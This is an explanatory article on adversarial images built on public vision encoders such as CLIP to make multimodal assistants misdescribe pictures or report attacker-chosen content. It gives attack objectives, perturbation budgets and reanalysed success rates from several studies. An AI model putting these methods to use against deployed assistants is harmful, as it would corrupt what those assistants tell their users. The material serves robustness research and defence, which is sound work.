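# Shared public vision encoders as an attack path into multimodal language models

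## How one public image encoder comes to sit inside many assistants

A multimodal assistant is a language model that takes an image and a written prompt and answers in text. Some assistants, such as LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, are open, meaning anyone can download their weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Others, such as GPT-4o and Gemini, run only on their owners' servers. In most open assistants, a separate network called the vision encoder first turns the image into lists of numbers called features, which the language model uses to answer.

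Good vision encoders are expensive to train, but several are free to use, so builders tend to start from the same few, especially CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. In *Break the Visual Perception*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) attacked eight open assistants, whose encoders were OpenAI's CLIP, another public encoder called EVA-CLIP, and further-trained variants.

Sharing encoders matters for security because of adversarial images, which are ordinary pictures altered slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a model misreads them. An attacker can compute the alteration on a public encoder (the surrogate) and then show the picture to an assistant whose weights are secret (the victim). The victim may misread the picture because it runs on the surrogate's own encoder weights, or on weights fine-tuned (trained a little further) from them. This is encoder reuse. The picture may instead disrupt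 vision encoders in general, including ones that other teams trained from scratch, which is general transfer.

The remedy depends on why attacks developed on a public encoder also work on an assistant. If the main reason is that the assistant reuses that encoder, its builder can retrain or replace the encoder and expect much of the danger to go away. If the main reason is that attacks transfer between models in general, changing the encoder or keeping its identity secret would help little.

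### Encoder, projector, language model

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, write an assistant as a single line:

y = L(M(f(I)), T)

The vision encoder f turns the image I into features. The projector M, a small network, converts those features into inputs that the language model L can process. L takes these inputs and the prompt T and produces the answer y.

LLaVA-1.5, described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), uses a CLIP encoder that takes pictures of 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, is a Vision Transformer, a network that cuts a picture into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. The "L" stands for large and the "14" for the width of each patch in pixels, so a picture yields 24 rows of 24 patches, 576 in all. The encoder produces a list of 1,024 numbers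 for each patch. A two-layer projector maps each list to the length that the language model, Vicuna, uses for its own words, and Vicuna processes the results as if they were part of the text. Vicuna receives nothing else from the picture, and no later part of the model goes back to the pixels to correct errors in the encoder's output.

*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a more elaborate connector, a trained network called the Q-Former, which uses 32 learned queries to extract the information relevant to text from the image features. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, the CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder outputs 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. The Q-Former reduces these to 32 vectors of 768, roughly a tenth as many numbers, and a linear layer fits them to the language model. This reduction could matter to an attacker, because changes to features that the Q-Former discards never reach the language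 model.

Builders often freeze the encoder, leaving its weights unchanged while they train the parts around it. According to *Large Multimodal Models* (2023), a set of conference tutorial notes, the makers of the first LLaVA trained only the projector in the first stage, then the projector and the language model together in the second. The encoder stayed frozen in both, as *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) also records. For BLIP-2, Li and colleagues froze the language model too and trained only the connecting part. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) treats this arrangement, frozen models joined by a small trainable bridge, as a template for reuse. A frozen encoder has the same weights inside the assistant as in its public release.

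Li and colleagues give two reasons for freezing. It prevents catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities when trained on a new task, and it reduces the computation needed for training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), who introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, needed 12 days on 256 graphics processors to train their largest Vision Transformer. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 around an already trained encoder in about a day on eight. That is 3,072 processor-days against about eight, and the newer chips used for LLaVA-1.5 account for only a small part of the difference.

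### How CLIP-style training aligns images and captions

Radford and colleagues collected 400 million images with their accompanying texts from the internet and trained two networks side by side, an image encoder f and a text encoder g. Such a pair is an image-text encoder. Each training step takes a batch of N image–caption pairs (N was 32,768). The two networks give every image and every caption a feature vector, and the training procedure compares each image with each caption by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. It then adjusts both networks so that the N true pairs become more similar and the N² − N false ones less so. Write sᵢⱼ for the cosine similarity of image i and caption j, divided by a scaling constant that the training also learns. The quantity to reduce is

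−(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp sᵢᵢ / Σⱼ exp sᵢⱼ ) + log( exp sᵢᵢ / Σⱼ exp sⱼᵢ ) ]

The first logarithm rises as image i becomes more similar to caption i relative to the other captions, and the second rises as caption i becomes more similar to image i relative to the other images. Training requires no hand labelling. To sort pictures into categories, a user writes a short caption for each category and picks the one most similar to the picture. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard classification test, without training on any of its 1.28 million labelled examples.

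These features capture the content a caption would mention, which is what a language model needs to talk about a picture. They are also useful to an attacker, because OpenAI published the weights and anyone can calculate how changing any pixel affects the features. Captions and images also share one vector space, so an attacker who wants an assistant to report something specific can describe it in words, run the words through the text encoder, and adjust an image to move its features toward the resulting vector.

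CLIP's training compares a single summary vector for each image, whereas assistants mostly work from separate vectors for patches of the image. Li and colleagues also took these from the encoder's second-to-last layer instead of its last. An alteration that moves the summary vector a long way may move the patch vectors much less, so two attacks on the same encoder can have quite different effects on the assistant's input. Wang and colleagues designed their attack to disturb both the summary vector and the patch vectors.

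### Which assistants contain which encoder

The builders of some well-known assistants name the encoder in their reports. *InstructBLIP* (2023) builds on the pretrained BLIP-2 models and uses their encoder. Wang and colleagues place MiniGPT-4 in the same family. Zhang and colleagues describe the encoders of three newer assistants, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL. A few assistants have no vision encoder. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines one of these, Fuyu, in which a single linear map turns each image patch directly into an input for the language model.

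| Assistant | Vision encoder | Relation to OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 | Source of the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14, 336-pixel version | fine-tuned from it | own report, Liu and colleagues |
| BLIP-2 | CLIP ViT-L/14 or EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14, depending on the version | same weights, or a separate image-text encoder | own report, Li and colleagues |
| InstructBLIP | taken over from BLIP-2 | as for BLIP-2 | own report, *InstructBLIP* |
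| MiniGPT-4 | BLIP-2 family | as for BLIP-2 | second-hand, Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL | a Vision Transformer for images at their native resolution | builder's own encoder | second-hand, Zhang and colleagues |
| InternVL3 | InternViT | builder's own encoder | second-hand, Zhang and colleagues |
| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | builder's own encoder; starting weights not stated | second-hand, Zhang and colleagues |
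| Fuyu | none | none | second-hand, Zhou and colleagues |

The first four assistants date from 2023, while Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL came out in 2025. So the models that researchers often attack are more likely to reuse CLIP in its original form than the newest models are. Researchers have long used LLaVA-1.5 in particular to test attacks, and *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) still uses it.

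### Degrees of kinship between surrogate and victim

A victim can be related to a given surrogate in five ways, ranging from using the same encoder to using a different one.

1. The victim contains the surrogate's frozen weights. BLIP-2 in its CLIP version stands in this relation to an attacker who works on CLIP ViT-L/14.
2. The victim contains weights that someone fine-tuned from the surrogate's. Radford and colleagues made the 336-pixel CLIP by training the finished ViT-L/14 for one more pass through the data at the higher resolution, so LLaVA-1.5 is related in this way to an attacker who uses the 224-pixel original.
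3. The victim has a separate encoder trained by the same method, as when the surrogate is CLIP and the victim runs on EVA-CLIP.
4. The victim has an encoder that the assistant's builder trained for it, such as InternViT.
5. The victim has no vision encoder, like Fuyu.

Encoder reuse covers the frozen and the fine-tuned weights. Success on any of the more distant victims counts as general transfer.

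The boundary between identical and fine-tuned encoders is less clear than the list suggests. Authors often write "CLIP ViT-L/14" for both the original CLIP encoder and the version in LLaVA-1.5, as Zhang and colleagues do for LLaVA. A reader who relies on the label alone will mistake fine-tuned weights for identical ones.

Encoders can also be related without sharing any weights. OpenCLIP is a family of open replications of CLIP, and some of its models were trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion image–caption pairs. According to *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023), those pairs had been filtered using OpenAI's CLIP. A model trained on LAION-2B therefore learned from pairs that CLIP rated as good matches, and it may have picked up some of CLIP's behavior. A developer's own encoder can be even more closely related to a public one if the developer started from public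 weights and renamed the result. Zhang and colleagues' description of MoonViT does not make clear whether it was built this way.

Fuyu is the extreme case because it has no vision encoder f for an attack image to disturb. Zhou and colleagues showed how much this changes the language model's input. They hid five-character access codes in pictures of documents and trained decoders to read the codes back from that input. They recovered 22 of 24 codes exactly from Fuyu but none from the encoder-based Qwen3-VL and InternVL, although the decoders did find where the code was in InternVL's image. A vision encoder discards fine pixel detail and keeps meaning, and an encoder attack corrupts this conversion.

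### The attack in one line

An attack on the encoder looks for an alteration δ of the image that solves

maximise d( f(I + δ), f(I) ) subject to |δ| ≤ ε for every pixel value

Here d measures the distance between two sets of features, and f is the surrogate's encoder. Zhang and colleagues give cosine distance as the usual choice for d; Wang and colleagues allow the mean squared error or the KL divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ. This attack is untargeted, meaning the attacker only wants the answer to be wrong. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the features z of another picture or of a sentence and minimises d( f(I + δ), z ) instead, so that the assistant reports content the attacker has chosen.

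The perturbation budget ε is the most that any pixel value may change. Each pixel has three colour values from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8, about 3% of the range. A person glancing at the picture will often not notice. The standard search procedure starts from a small or zero change, finds which direction to move each pixel value to improve the objective, takes a small step, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats.

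Attack research more broadly defines success by the model's output. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) defines the untargeted objective as maximising the loss between the model's answer and the true one, and the targeted objective as minimising the loss between the model's answer and the one the attacker wants. An attacker who optimises these directly needs the entire assistant. The encoder attack optimises the encoder's features instead of the answer, so the attacker needs neither the language model nor the user's question, and Wang and colleagues found that the resulting images misled assistants across different prompts. Encoder attacks can also be faster. Zhang and colleagues measured between 5.6 and 10.3 seconds per image for four of them, against 28.4 seconds for an attack that optimised through a complete assistant.

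### What the attacker has to know

Researchers classify attacks by the attacker's access to the victim model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can directly calculate how its answer depends on each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model. Jain and colleagues divide black-box methods into querying the victim repeatedly to learn from its replies, and preparing the image on another model in the hope that it transfers. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows part of the victim, such as its encoder.

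These labels are applied inconsistently when the encoder is shared. Wang and colleagues compute their images on the public encoder used by the assistants they attack, and call the attack grey-box. Zhang and colleagues also compute images on a public CLIP model, show them to LLaVA (among other victims) without querying it first, and call the setting black-box. The attacker does much the same thing in both papers, but only Wang and colleagues count a copy of the victim's encoder, obtained from its original publisher, as access to the victim.

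Jain and colleagues tabulated 65 studies of attacks on multimodal models and classed 36 as black-box, 16 as white-box and 4 as grey-box; the other 9 mixed several settings. Some of the attacks in the 36 black-box studies may well owe part of their success to an encoder that the attacker had full access to. According to Zhang and colleagues, most encoder attacks assume that the victim's encoder is identical or very similar to the surrogate's.

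### Two conditions for success

For an image made on a surrogate to change an assistant's answer, two things have to happen, and Zhang and colleagues give each a name. Cross-encoder transferability means that the alteration, computed on the surrogate's encoder, also changes the features that the victim's encoder produces. Encoder-to-model transferability means that the changed features get through the projector and the language model and alter the text. They score an image as a success when

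L( M( f(I + δ) ), T ) ≠ y

where every part now belongs to the victim and y is the correct answer.

If the victim reuses the surrogate's frozen weights, the first condition holds almost automatically, because both models run the same calculation. Only earlier processing of the image, such as resizing or compression by the assistant's software, can spoil the effect. The attack then depends on the second condition, which can fail. The projector may drop the altered features, as BLIP-2's Q-Former could, or the language model may rely on parts of the picture that the alteration hardly touched. Zhang and colleagues compared the fifth of the image patches that weighed most in CLIP ViT-L/14 with the fifth that weighed most in LLaVA while it wrote its answer. The overlap was 0.112 on a scale where 1 means identical sets, and two random selections of a fifth would overlap by about 0.111. Their measure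 rests on attention maps, which are an imperfect guide to what a network uses, but the result is a reason not to assume that an attacker who can manipulate the encoder's features can also control the answer.

If the victim model uses a separately trained encoder, the attack may barely change its features, and any change may not survive the remaining steps.

### Telling reuse from general transfer

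The basic method is to show the same adversarial images to matched victims, which are assistants that reuse the surrogate's encoder, and to mismatched victims, which are assistants that do not. The attack success rate is the share of images that have the intended effect. This rate also includes ordinary errors, so the rate for random noise of the same size is needed for comparison.

Suppose, hypothetically, that an attack succeeds on 80% of images with matched victims and 30% with mismatched ones, and that random noise within the same budget produces a "success" in 5% of cases for both groups. Noise then accounts for 5 points of the 80% success rate on matched victims. General transfer accounts for the next 25, since the attack also succeeded at that rate beyond noise on mismatched victims, which don't have a copy of the surrogate's encoder. Encoder reuse accounts for the remaining 50, or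 two thirds of the 75 points above noise.

The same invented figures can be read another way. On matched victims the first condition almost certainly holds, so the 75 points indicate how often altered features change the answer. If the mismatched assistants are just as sensitive to altered features, their 25 points mean that the alteration carried over to a different encoder about one time in three.

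Both readings hold only if the two groups are alike in everything except the encoder. The images, the budget, the question and the rule for judging an answer are easy to match, though even the budget can be misleading. In the method of Zhang and colleagues, ε is an average over the picture, and the regions that match the caption are allowed larger changes than the background. A single pixel value in those regions can therefore change by more than 8/255 even though the reported ε is 8/255.

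Each victim also needs its own baseline. When assistants sorted small pictures into ten categories without any attack, Zhang and colleagues list error rates from 2.2% for GPT-4o to 54.0% for OpenFlamingo, an open assistant. They define success as turning a correct answer into a wrong one, but untouched pictures would score zero under that rule, so the figures in the table look like plain error rates. If they are, a 60% rate under attack would be about 58 points above the baseline for GPT-4o but only 6 points above it for OpenFlamingo. In the invented example, if noise fooled the mismatched victims 20% of the time while the matched ones stayed at 5%, general transfer would shrink from 25 points to 10 and the effect of reuse would grow from 50 points to 65, with both attack success rates unchanged. The correction matters most for untargeted attacks, because random noise will hardly ever make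 an assistant name the object a targeted attacker has chosen.

Differences between the assistants themselves are harder to remove. In the encoder table above, the assistants that reuse CLIP are from 2023, and those with their own encoders are mostly from 2025. The newer ones also have different language models and process images at other resolutions, and any of these differences could make them harder to fool. A researcher who only subtracted one group's result from the other's would attribute the whole gap to the encoder. Attacking the same victim with different surrogates avoids this problem, but some surrogates may produce weaker attacks on every victim, whether or not the victim is related to the surrogate.

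Small numbers of images or victims also limit the comparison. With 100 images per group, and treating the groups as independent, the 50-point gap in the example has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. With 1,000 images, the margin falls to about 4. More images don't help a study with only two matched assistants, because one unusual model can shift the average. Misclassifying a victim also distorts the result. If a victim labeled as mismatched actually uses weights fine-tuned from the surrogate's, its high success rate counts as general transfer, and the study underestimates the share due to reuse.

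The most direct way around these problems is to build the assistant twice with the same language model, training data and type of projector, changing only the encoder. The projector must be trained from scratch each time because it learns to translate the features of one particular encoder. But it is a small network, and when the language model stays frozen, it is the only part that needs training.

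## The 2023 test: images made on CLIP and BLIP, shown to six open models

In May 2023, Zhao, Pang and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, computed adversarial images on public image-text encoders and tested them on open models whose weights they treated as secret. The attack was targeted, so each image was meant to make a model give a chosen false description. The surrogates included CLIP and BLIP, an earlier relative of BLIP-2. The six victim models were BLIP, BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA, UniDiffuser (which generates both images and text) and Img2Prompt (which describes an image in words and passes them to a language model).

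Many later papers build on this study. *Chain of Attack* (Xie, Bie and colleagues, 2024) used the study's transfer methods as baselines, and *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models through Intermediate Projector Guidance* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed the study's test set-up.

### Matching a caption, or a picture of the caption

Let t be the target caption, f the surrogate's image encoder and g its text encoder. Image-text matching uses the caption's own feature vector as the goal:

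maximise cos( f(I + δ), g(t) ) subject to |δ| ≤ ε for every pixel value

Image-image matching takes a detour. The attacker gives the caption to a text-to-image model G, such as Stable Diffusion, and uses the features of the picture that G draws:

maximise cos( f(I + δ), f(G(t)) ) subject to the same limit

Zhao and colleagues found that image-text matching worked well on the surrogates but transferred poorly to other models, while image-image matching transferred better. They already had reason to distrust the text target, since earlier research suggested that image-text encoders treat a sentence somewhat like a bag of words, capturing little of how the words relate.

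The geometry of CLIP's feature space probably matters too. CLIP's training does not require an image and its caption to have the same vector, and in practice images and captions occupy different regions of the shared space. An attacker who pushes an image's features toward a caption's vector therefore moves them toward a region that ordinary images do not occupy, and the search can get closer by exploiting quirks of the surrogate that no other encoder shares. If the target is a generated picture instead, a real image can reach it, and a different encoder is more likely to have learned something similar about that kind of image.

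Because the attack relies on a generated picture, it can only be as good as that picture. If Stable Diffusion leaves out the most important object in the caption, the adversarial image will leave it out too.

In one example from the study, the clean picture showed a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square, and the target was a small bird in the snow. Zhao and colleagues examined the pictures with GradCAM, which marks the regions of a picture most relevant to a given text. For a question about the teddy bear, GradCAM marked the right area of the clean picture but not of the altered one. For a description of the bird, the altered picture produced a heat map much like the one for the generated bird picture.

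### The design and the score

Each trial paired a photograph from ImageNet with a randomly chosen caption from MS-COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with captions written by people. The budget was 8/255 and the search ran for 100 steps. To show how the budget affects visible quality, Zhao and colleagues reported LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look to a person, for one image at several budgets. It was 0.019 at 4/255, 0.054 at 8/255 and 0.116 at 16/255, more than doubling each time the budget doubled.

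To grade the answers, they compared the victim's text a with the target caption t, using the text encoders of several CLIP models. The published "ensemble" figure is an average over five of them:

score(a, t) = (1/5) Σₖ cos( gₖ(a), gₖ(t) )

This scoring gives partial credit. In one demonstration the target was a sea otter with a pearl earring, and the victim model described the altered picture as a painting of a sea otter in a colourful hoodie. That answer includes the otter but not the earring, so it should score well above an unrelated sentence but below a perfect match.

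Across the six victims, clean images scored between 0.388 and 0.461, even though their descriptions have nothing to do with the target. The description and the target text are both short English descriptions of pictures, and CLIP's text encoders give any two of those fairly similar vectors. Nothing in the training discourages this. The CLIP loss stays the same if every similarity in a batch rises by a constant c, because the factor exp(c) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The training also compares captions only with images, never with each other.

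Researchers therefore need a baseline for comparison. *MAA* (2025), a later paper that attacked MiniGPT-4 and Llama 3.2, uses the score between clean images and a randomly shuffled set of the same images. In the 2023 study, the clean-image score is the baseline, and the gain above it measures the attack's effect.

### Results, and the missing pairing of surrogate and victim

The share of each gain that comes from encoder reuse depends on which surrogate produced the images for each victim. The presentation slides for *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) give CLIP's ViT-B/32 as an example of a surrogate. The notes published with the paper's code describe one set of tools for BLIP, BLIP-2 and Img2Prompt and another for UniDiffuser. Neither document matches each victim to a surrogate, so the table lists each victim's relation to both candidate surrogates.

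| Victim | What processes the image | Clean image | Image-image matching | Gain | Relation to CLIP ViT-B/32 | Relation to BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | its own encoder | 0.450 | 0.755 | 0.305 | separate | same weights, or fine-tuned |
| UniDiffuser | CLIP ViT-B/32, plus a network that compresses the pixels | 0.402 | 0.700 | 0.298 | same weights | separate |
| MiniGPT-4 | encoder and Q-Former from the BLIP-2 family | 0.417 | 0.522 | 0.105 | separate | separate |
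| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP or CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.452 | 0.543 | 0.091 | separate | separate |
| Img2Prompt | BLIP, which writes captions | 0.461 | 0.476 | 0.015 | separate | same weights, or fine-tuned |
| LLaVA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.388 | 0.400 | 0.012 | separate | separate |

The two large gains are on BLIP and UniDiffuser, each of which contains one of the candidate surrogates. This looks like encoder reuse, but the interpretation depends on which model produced the images shown to BLIP, and the other numbers can't settle that. If the images came from BLIP, the attacker was working on nearly the whole victim, so the gain of 0.305 is weak evidence about transfer, and general transfer would account for gains of about 0.1 at most. If all the images came from CLIP ViT-B/32, the BLIP result would be the strongest case of general transfer in the study, slightly larger than the gain on UniDiffuser, which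 has CLIP's own weights.

Neither explanation fits Img2Prompt well. It uses BLIP to process the picture, so images made on BLIP should have affected it strongly, but its score rose by only 0.015. Those images may have been made on CLIP instead. Or the altered features may have lost their influence because Img2Prompt's language model receives only sentences that BLIP wrote about the picture.

MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 are separate from both candidates, at least in their weights, so their gains are the best evidence of general transfer in the study. They are not independent tests, though, because MiniGPT-4 takes its vision components from BLIP-2.

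### What a gain of 0.1 is worth

An average similarity score does not show how many images worked. A gain of 0.1 could mean that a minority of images succeeded completely or that every answer moved slightly toward the target. Xie and colleagues objected to the score for this reason and had a language model grade each answer instead. An answer got 1 if it matched the target, 0.5 if it matched neither the original picture nor the target, and 0 if the attack had failed.

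They ran the two transfer objectives from 2023 on several victim models and reported both similarity scores and judged rates of targeted success. For UniDiffuser, their similarity scores matched the original study's, at 40.2 for clean images and 70.0 for image-image matching on a scale of 100, and the judged success rate was 90.0%. So a gain of 0.3 on a scale of 1 does correspond to an attack that usually works.

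Smaller score gains are harder to convert into success rates. On SmallCap, a compact captioning model, image-text matching raised the score by 0.077 and succeeded 22.1% of the time, while image-image matching raised it by 0.177 and succeeded 47.1% of the time. An unrelated attack on UniDiffuser raised the score by 0.132 but succeeded only 8.1% of the time. Judging by these results, the gains on MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 could correspond to success on anywhere from fewer than one image in ten to about one in three.

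The similarity score can rank two attacks in the wrong order. On ViECap, another captioning model, image-text matching scored higher than image-image matching (77.0 against 75.4), but the judge rated image-image matching more successful (76.6% against 69.3%).

### Why LLaVA barely moved

LLaVA's gain was the smallest of the six, although its CLIP encoder might seem to make it especially vulnerable to images made on CLIP.

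The attack is unlikely to have worked on LLaVA without the score showing it. LLaVA can answer at length, and a paragraph that mentions the target among other things may be only slightly more similar to a one-line caption. But Xie and colleagues used a judge that assessed the meaning of the answers, and it also found few successes. With image-image matching, the targeted success rate was 2.6% on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA and 3.6% on the 13-billion-parameter version. The broader "fooled" rates were 4.7% and 6.9%.

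Those targeted figures probably overstate how often the attacks succeeded. Xie and colleagues define the success rate as the average of the judge's scores, so an answer that is merely wrong counts as half a success. If p is the share of full matches and q the share of merely wrong answers, the targeted rate is p + q/2 and the fooled rate is p + q, so p is twice the targeted rate minus the fooled rate. On that reading, the smaller LLaVA reported the chosen content for about 0.5% of images and the larger for 0.3%, compared with 81.6% for UniDiffuser. Every LLaVA row in Xie and colleagues' results gives a value between 0.3% and 0.6%, including the row for their own stronger attack, which suggests that the attacks hardly ever made LLaVA report the intended content.

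A better candidate explanation is the mismatch between the features that the attack changes and the features that LLaVA uses. Zhao and colleagues matched summary vectors, whereas LLaVA's language model works from the vectors for individual patches. Cao and colleagues criticise earlier targeted attacks for squeezing a whole scene into one vector and ignoring the projector. Their attack instead optimises the image on a Q-Former, the connector from BLIP-2. It takes whichever of the Q-Former's 32 outputs is most similar to the target caption and makes that output more similar. This attack outperformed the earlier ones when tested on BLIP-2. However, BLIP-2 contains a further-trained version of the same Q-Former, so the improvement may be due as much to the surrogate's similarity to BLIP-2 as to the more detailed target.

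The two captioning models offer a rough check on how much patch vectors matter. Both take their image features from CLIP, but ViECap bases its text on the summary vector, while SmallCap's language model attends to the patches. Image-image matching succeeded 76.6% of the time on ViECap and 47.1% on SmallCap. The difference is in the expected direction, although SmallCap also draws on captions retrieved from a database, which could make its answers more accurate under attack. SmallCap's rate is still far above LLaVA's 2.6%, so reliance on patch vectors can explain only part of LLaVA's resistance.

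If the surrogate was the CLIP model ViT-B/32, as in the slides, then LLaVA, which uses ViT-L/14, did not share the attacker's encoder. OpenAI trained the two CLIP models separately, and they have no weights in common. At 224 by 224 pixels, ViT-B/32 divides a picture into 49 patches and ViT-L/14 divides it into 256, so there is no particular reason to expect an alteration tuned to the large patches of one to disturb the small patches of the other. LLaVA would then be about as distantly related to the surrogate as a model built on EVA-CLIP.

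This explanation fits the figures best, but the study cannot confirm it, because LLaVA differs from UniDiffuser in much more than its encoder. Xie and colleagues suggest another cause, that models with more parameters resist targeted attacks better. Their results on two versions of LLaVA give this little support. The larger version has a language model nearly twice the size and the same kind of encoder. The success rate of image-image matching was slightly higher on it, 3.6% compared with 2.6%, although their explanation predicts a fall. Their own attack did slightly worse on the larger version, 12.3% compared with 14.5%. Both differences are far smaller than the gap of more than 80 points between LLaVA and UniDiffuser.

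Images made without access to LLaVA could also fool it. Xie and colleagues combined the features of the image with those of a caption, rewrote the caption at every step to describe the altered picture, and pushed the combined features away from the original content and toward the target. This fooled the smaller LLaVA on 28.4% of images, six times the rate for image-image matching. In almost all of those cases, the model gave a wrong answer but not the one the attacker wanted.

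### What "high success" covers

According to the notes published with the code, the method makes models give whatever answer the attacker wants, regardless of the picture. The paper's abstract also reports surprisingly high success. These claims describe the complete method, which has a second stage after transfer. In that stage, the attacker queries the victim many times with slightly different versions of the image and uses the replies to estimate which pixel changes bring the answer closer to the target. On Img2Prompt and LLaVA, most of the improvement came from these queries.

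The query stage also has an advantage in the grading, because it searches for changes that make the victim's text more similar to the target caption according to a text encoder, and the reported score measures the same kind of similarity. Transfer alone lacks this advantage because it never uses the victim's answers.

The slides include two pictures altered with the complete method that the victim model still described correctly. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues added random Gaussian noise to finished adversarial images, and the attack gradually stopped working as the noise grew stronger.

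## Attacks on the encoder alone, across assistants that share it

The 2023 study did not identify which surrogate produced the images for each victim. Later researchers avoided this problem by computing the images on the victim's encoder alone. Their attacks usually make the assistant's answers wrong, but are much less reliable at making it report content the attacker chose.

### What VT-Attack disturbs

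In 2024 Wang and colleagues tested an attack of this kind, VT-Attack, on eight assistants. It looks for one alteration that damages the encoder's output in several ways at once. Leaving out averaging constants, the objective is

maximise Σᵢ D(v′ᵢ, vᵢ) + Σᵢ D(v′ᵢ, cᵢ) + 1 / (1 + cos(s′, t)) subject to |δ| ≤ ε for every pixel value

Here vᵢ is the encoder's vector for patch i of the clean picture, and v′ᵢ is its vector for the same patch of the altered picture. D is the mean squared error or the KL divergence, s′ is the altered picture's summary vector, and t is the matching text encoder's feature vector for the correct caption.

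The first sum moves each patch vector away from its original value. The second moves it away from cᵢ, the centre of the cluster that contains patch i. Wang and colleagues form these clusters from the clean vectors, since patches that show the same object tend to have similar vectors. They include the second sum because a vector can move far from its original value and still lie near the rest of its cluster. The last term grows as the summary vector becomes less similar to the caption.

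### Eight assistants on three encoders

Wang and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 8/255 and asked each assistant for a one-sentence description. They used CLIP to score how similar each description was to the original photograph. Descriptions of unaltered photographs scored between 30 and 33. For comparison, they ran an attack that optimises the image through the complete assistant.

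| Encoder | Assistant | Language model | Clean picture | Attack through the whole assistant | VT-Attack | Fall under VT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L | LLaVA | LLaMA-2-13B | 31.9 | 24.9 | 20.3 | 11.6 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L | Otter | MPT-7B | 30.9 | 26.5 | 16.8 | 14.1 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L | LLaMA-Adapter-v2 | LLaMA-7B | 31.5 | 22.1 | 18.2 | 13.3 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L | OpenFlamingo | MPT-7B | 32.0 | 24.4 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
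| EVA-CLIP ViT-g | BLIP-2 | OPT-2.7B | 30.4 | 24.3 | 20.3 | 10.1 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-g | MiniGPT-4 | Vicuna-7B | 32.5 | 26.5 | 20.6 | 11.8 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-g | InstructBLIP | Vicuna-7B | 31.1 | 24.6 | 20.5 | 10.6 |
| Further-trained ViT-L | mPLUG-Owl2 | LLaMA-2-7B | 32.6 | 21.1 | 17.1 | 15.5 |

The mPLUG-Owl2 figure leaves out the caption term, because that encoder has no matching text encoder.

A small amount of random noise changed the scores by at most 0.3, so the drops come from the attack. The table has no score for a description of an unrelated picture, so it is less clear how close a score of 20 is to complete failure. Manual grading is easier to interpret, and by that measure 91.4% of Otter's captions were wrong under VT-Attack, compared with 8.9% under noise.

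Manual grading also showed an advantage for VT-Attack over attacking the whole assistant. The whole-assistant attack spoiled 81.2% of Otter's captions but only 13.7% of its answers to general questions, such as whether the picture contains a pen. Noise spoiled 11.4% of those answers, and VT-Attack spoiled 71.5%. An image optimised through the language model depends partly on the prompt used during the attack, whereas the encoder's features are the same for every prompt.

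BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP all use a Q-Former as the connector, which could in principle discard the damage. All three still lost 10 to 12 points, about as much as LLaVA, whose projector does not compress the encoder's output. They lost less on average than the four assistants on OpenAI's CLIP (10.8 points against 13.4), but the two groups differ in both encoder and connector, so either could explain the gap.

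Wang and colleagues tested each image only on assistants that use the encoder it was computed on. They did not test the CLIP images on BLIP-2 or the EVA-CLIP images on LLaVA, so the study has no results across encoder groups. mPLUG-Owl2 was the only victim with its encoder, so its result does not test sharing between assistants. Without a success rate for victims with a different encoder, it is unclear how much of the success depended on the shared encoder. Other researchers have since used VT-Attack as a baseline on victims with other encoders.

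### Why changing the features is enough

The language model receives only the encoder's features from a picture, so the encoder is a single point of failure. If an altered picture of a dog had exactly the same features as a picture of a car, the assistant would describe the dog as a car.

Real attacks change the features less completely, so it matters whether the change survives the projector. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, proved a lower bound for a linear projector, such as the one in the first LLaVA. If W is the projector's weight matrix and Δz is the change in the patch vectors, the change at the language model's input satisfies

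‖Δz W‖ ≥ σ_min(W) · ‖Δz‖

where σ_min(W) is the smallest factor by which W can scale any vector. If that factor is above zero, the projector cannot cancel the change. This is possible in LLaVA because the projector's output vectors are longer than its input vectors.

The proof of the bound does not directly cover LLaVA-1.5, whose two-layer projector has a non-linear step between the layers. Some changes to the encoder's output must disappear in a Q-Former, although VT-Attack's results show that enough of them get through for the attack to work. A large change at the language model's input also does not guarantee a different answer.

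Mei and colleagues also explain why an attacker should target the patch vectors. Attacking only the summary vector moves the patch vectors only as a side effect. For the same amount of change in the attacked vectors, the paper's second proposition bounds the effect of this on the projector's output at about 3/√n of the effect of attacking the patch vectors directly, where n is the number of patches (about 0.19 for 256 patches). VEAttack therefore minimises the cosine similarity between the clean and altered patch vectors and ignores the summary vector. Mei and colleagues report that it reduced captioning scores by 94.5% and visual question answering scores by 75.7%.

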